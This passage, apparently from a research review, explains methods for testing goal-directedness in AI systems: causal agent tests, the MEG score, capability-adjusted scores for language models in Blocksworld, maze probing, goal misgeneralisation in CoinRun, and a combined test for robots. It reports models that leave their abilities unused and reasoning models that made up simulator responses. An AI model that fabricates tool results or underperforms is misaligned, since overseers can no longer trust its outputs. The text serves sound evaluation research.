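Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat. If somebody replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the device on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooling device, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it counts as an agent.

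The same reasoning applies to a robot whose network no longer changes after training. If engineers reverse its controls and retrain it, and it succeeds again, they have shown that the training process adapts, but not that the robot would have adapted without retraining. To assess the robot alone, they must keep its weights fixed or allow only the learning that it does by itself. A network with fixed weights can still pass the test if it receives a record of its recent actions and their effects, and uses that record to choose different actions.

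A system can fail this test because it lacks information. A mouse that hasn't learned about the change in the ice will head right however much it wants the cheese, so experimenters have to give it a chance to find out. A robot can also pass with a trained routine if it practised with both normal and reversed controls and stored a response for each. Kenton and colleagues warn that their method for finding agents can produce false positives. They guarantee a correct result only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always chooses the best policy for its situation, which no current robot does.

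### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal definition gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea that a goal is whatever helps to predict a system into a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). Researchers choose a candidate goal and express it as a utility *U*, which is higher for better outcomes. They then predict what a system with that goal would do, assuming as little as possible about it otherwise. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action *d* in situation *s* is:

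π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β*U*(*s*, *d*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*s*, *d*′))

*U*(*s*, *d*) is the utility to expect from that action, and the sum runs over all available actions *d*′. The number β represents how strongly the system favours better outcomes. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The score shows how much better the best of these predictions does than a random guess among *n* actions:

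MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)]

The average covers the situations and actions that actually occur. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

In the paper's example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. The best prediction is then also 80%, and the calculation is:

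0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still acted perfectly. More policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. But when they used a computer to search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the real one.

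The result therefore depends on which goals researchers think to try, which is one reason Rajcic and Søgaard deny that such scores are objective. A system's score may be misleadingly low if researchers leave out the goal it is pursuing. If they allow any goal at all, including "make exactly these movements", every policy without randomness gets the maximum score.

A high score doesn't rule out a routine either. Suppose a cabinet always stands to the left of a robot, and the robot always goes left. The goals "reach the cabinet" and "go left" both score 0.69. If researchers move the cabinet to the right in half of the trials and the robot keeps going left, the score for "reach the cabinet" falls to 0, while the score for "go left" stays at 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only under the observed conditions. They suggest that changing those conditions,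 as in the causal definition, could separate a true goal from one that coincides with it.

### Allowing for limited ability

All these tests can underrate a clumsy robot. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by measuring how much of its ability a system uses:

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

*R* is the system's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of random choices, and *R*\* is the estimated result if the system fully used its abilities. To estimate *R*\*, the researchers test the system on each part of the task separately, then simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did in those tests.

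One set of tests places language models in Blocksworld, a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong, so it should measure each block several times and average the results. Suppose towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, the model could average 17 cm by making full use of its measuring ability, and its towers actually average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. Other tasks require the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build such towers while the simulator replaces some of its actions with random ones and inserts distracting text.

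The group tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't get it to use its abilities fully. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, and the group left out reasoning models because they often made up the simulator's responses. So the results are useful mainly as evidence that a system can have an ability and not use it.

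In another of the group's tasks, the model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a certain height, and the model can rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models with higher goal-directedness also tended to rebuild more.

When the task was only to measure a block, weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output, which researchers could mistake for diligence if they only counted measurements. The formula assumes that the model tries hard on the separate parts. If it doesn't, *R*\* will be too low and the score too high. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead of the goal in the instruction.

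A system may also use its abilities fully but have a wrong picture of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this in OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated mazes. They trained a classifier to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal values. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one.

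That figure may overstate how many errors came from a wrong picture, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good and some matches will occur by chance. Also, only about 70% of the squares in the reconstruction were correct. Editing the internal values in a single layer of the network didn't change the model's choices. They changed only when the researchers edited all the layers at once, so it is unclear how much the model relies on the picture the classifier recovered.

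### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

When a locked door blocked the way in the mazes, the model always fetched the key and reached its destination. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. They suspect the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys lead to progress.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its trainers intended. The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided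 enemies, but it usually passed the coin and ran to the end.

The intended goal and the substitute can coincide in other ways. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

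An agent can have a moderate success rate without pursuing the goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, close to a baseline agent's 55.50%. The trained agent often ran into the coin on its way and otherwise went straight past it.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in new levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents are trained to minimise their largest regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) on any level, rather than to maximise their average result. The paper proves that maximising the average can still produce goal misgeneralisation, but that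 getting close enough to the lowest achievable maximum regret prevents it. In practice, the regret-based methods were more robust but didn't always get that close.

A devaluation test can only show whether a system is pursuing the outcome that the experimenters devalued. If they made the coin worthless, the CoinRun agent would keep running to the right and would seem to be acting from habit. But it might be pursuing the end of the level, which would still have its value.

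### A combined test for robots

These tests have different weaknesses, so researchers could combine them. Suppose a robot has been trained equally to put mugs in a cabinet and bowls on a rack. Its weights stay fixed during the test unless the robot normally updates them itself.

The researchers first block the route with an obstacle that was absent from training, such as a folding screen. They also test a version of the robot that tries detours from a fixed list, because this can work as well as diagnosing the problem. If the original robot gets past the screen more often than the fixed-list version, luck and blind retrying become less likely explanations. The original robot may still have a general routine for getting around obstacles.

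Next, researchers make one outcome worthless while the robot is working. If the robot learned from rewards, they could interrupt it, show it mugs that are already in the cabinet and give no reward for them, while still rewarding bowls on the rack. If a language model directs the robot and its task is to keep the mugs clean for guests, they could mention that someone has just painted the inside of the cabinet. The robot would then have to work out that a mug in there would be ruined, since nobody has told it to stop. They should check separately that it has registered the change, for example by offering it a choice between the two tasks. A VLA trained only on demonstrations has no stored value to update, so researchers could only change its instruction, which would test whether it follows the new one.

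The most informative trials combine the worthless outcome with the screen. If the robot goes around the screen in 16 of 20 trials with a bowl and in 4 of 20 with a mug, its devaluation index is 0.6, so the detour depends on what it leads to. If the mug figure is 15 of 20 instead, the index is 0.03, and the detour looks like a routine.

Finally, the researchers change the effect of a familiar action. Suppose a green button opens the cabinet and the rack's cover, and a red button locks them. They swap the functions and let the robot try both buttons while it has nothing to put away. Then they give it a bowl and record only its first choice, because it could find the right button later by trial and error.

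| Test | Counts for goal pursuit | Counts against it | Must be ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New obstacle | It gets past more often than a robot with a fixed list of detours | It repeats its usual movement | Similar obstacles in the training data |
| Worthless outcome | It abandons the mug but still delivers the bowl | It makes the same detour for both | It never registered the change |
| Swapped buttons | It presses red first | It presses green first | Practice with swapped buttons, or too little chance to learn about the swap |

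Researchers should also move the cabinet in some trials. If the robot skilfully gets round the screen but arrives where the cabinet used to stand, it is trying to reach that place or following a route, rather than trying to store mugs. Researchers can compare such candidate goals by calculating MEG for each on the same trials.

Experimenters should also test each part of the task separately. If the robot can move the screen in 60% of trials and deliver a bowl along a clear route in 90%, it should manage both in about 54%. If it succeeds in 50% of the combined trials and random movements never succeed, its goal-directedness by the capability-adjusted formula is 0.50 / 0.54 = 0.93, so its failures are mostly due to limited ability. If a robot can't move the screen even when that is its only task, its failure in the combined trials doesn't show whether it pursues the goal.

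A robot might also pass one part of the test and fail another. If it abandons the worthless mug but keeps pressing the green button, its behaviour depends on the outcome, but it hasn't updated what it knows about the action. If it presses the right button but keeps making detours for the worthless mug, it can adapt its means, but there is no evidence that it does so to get the mug into the cabinet.
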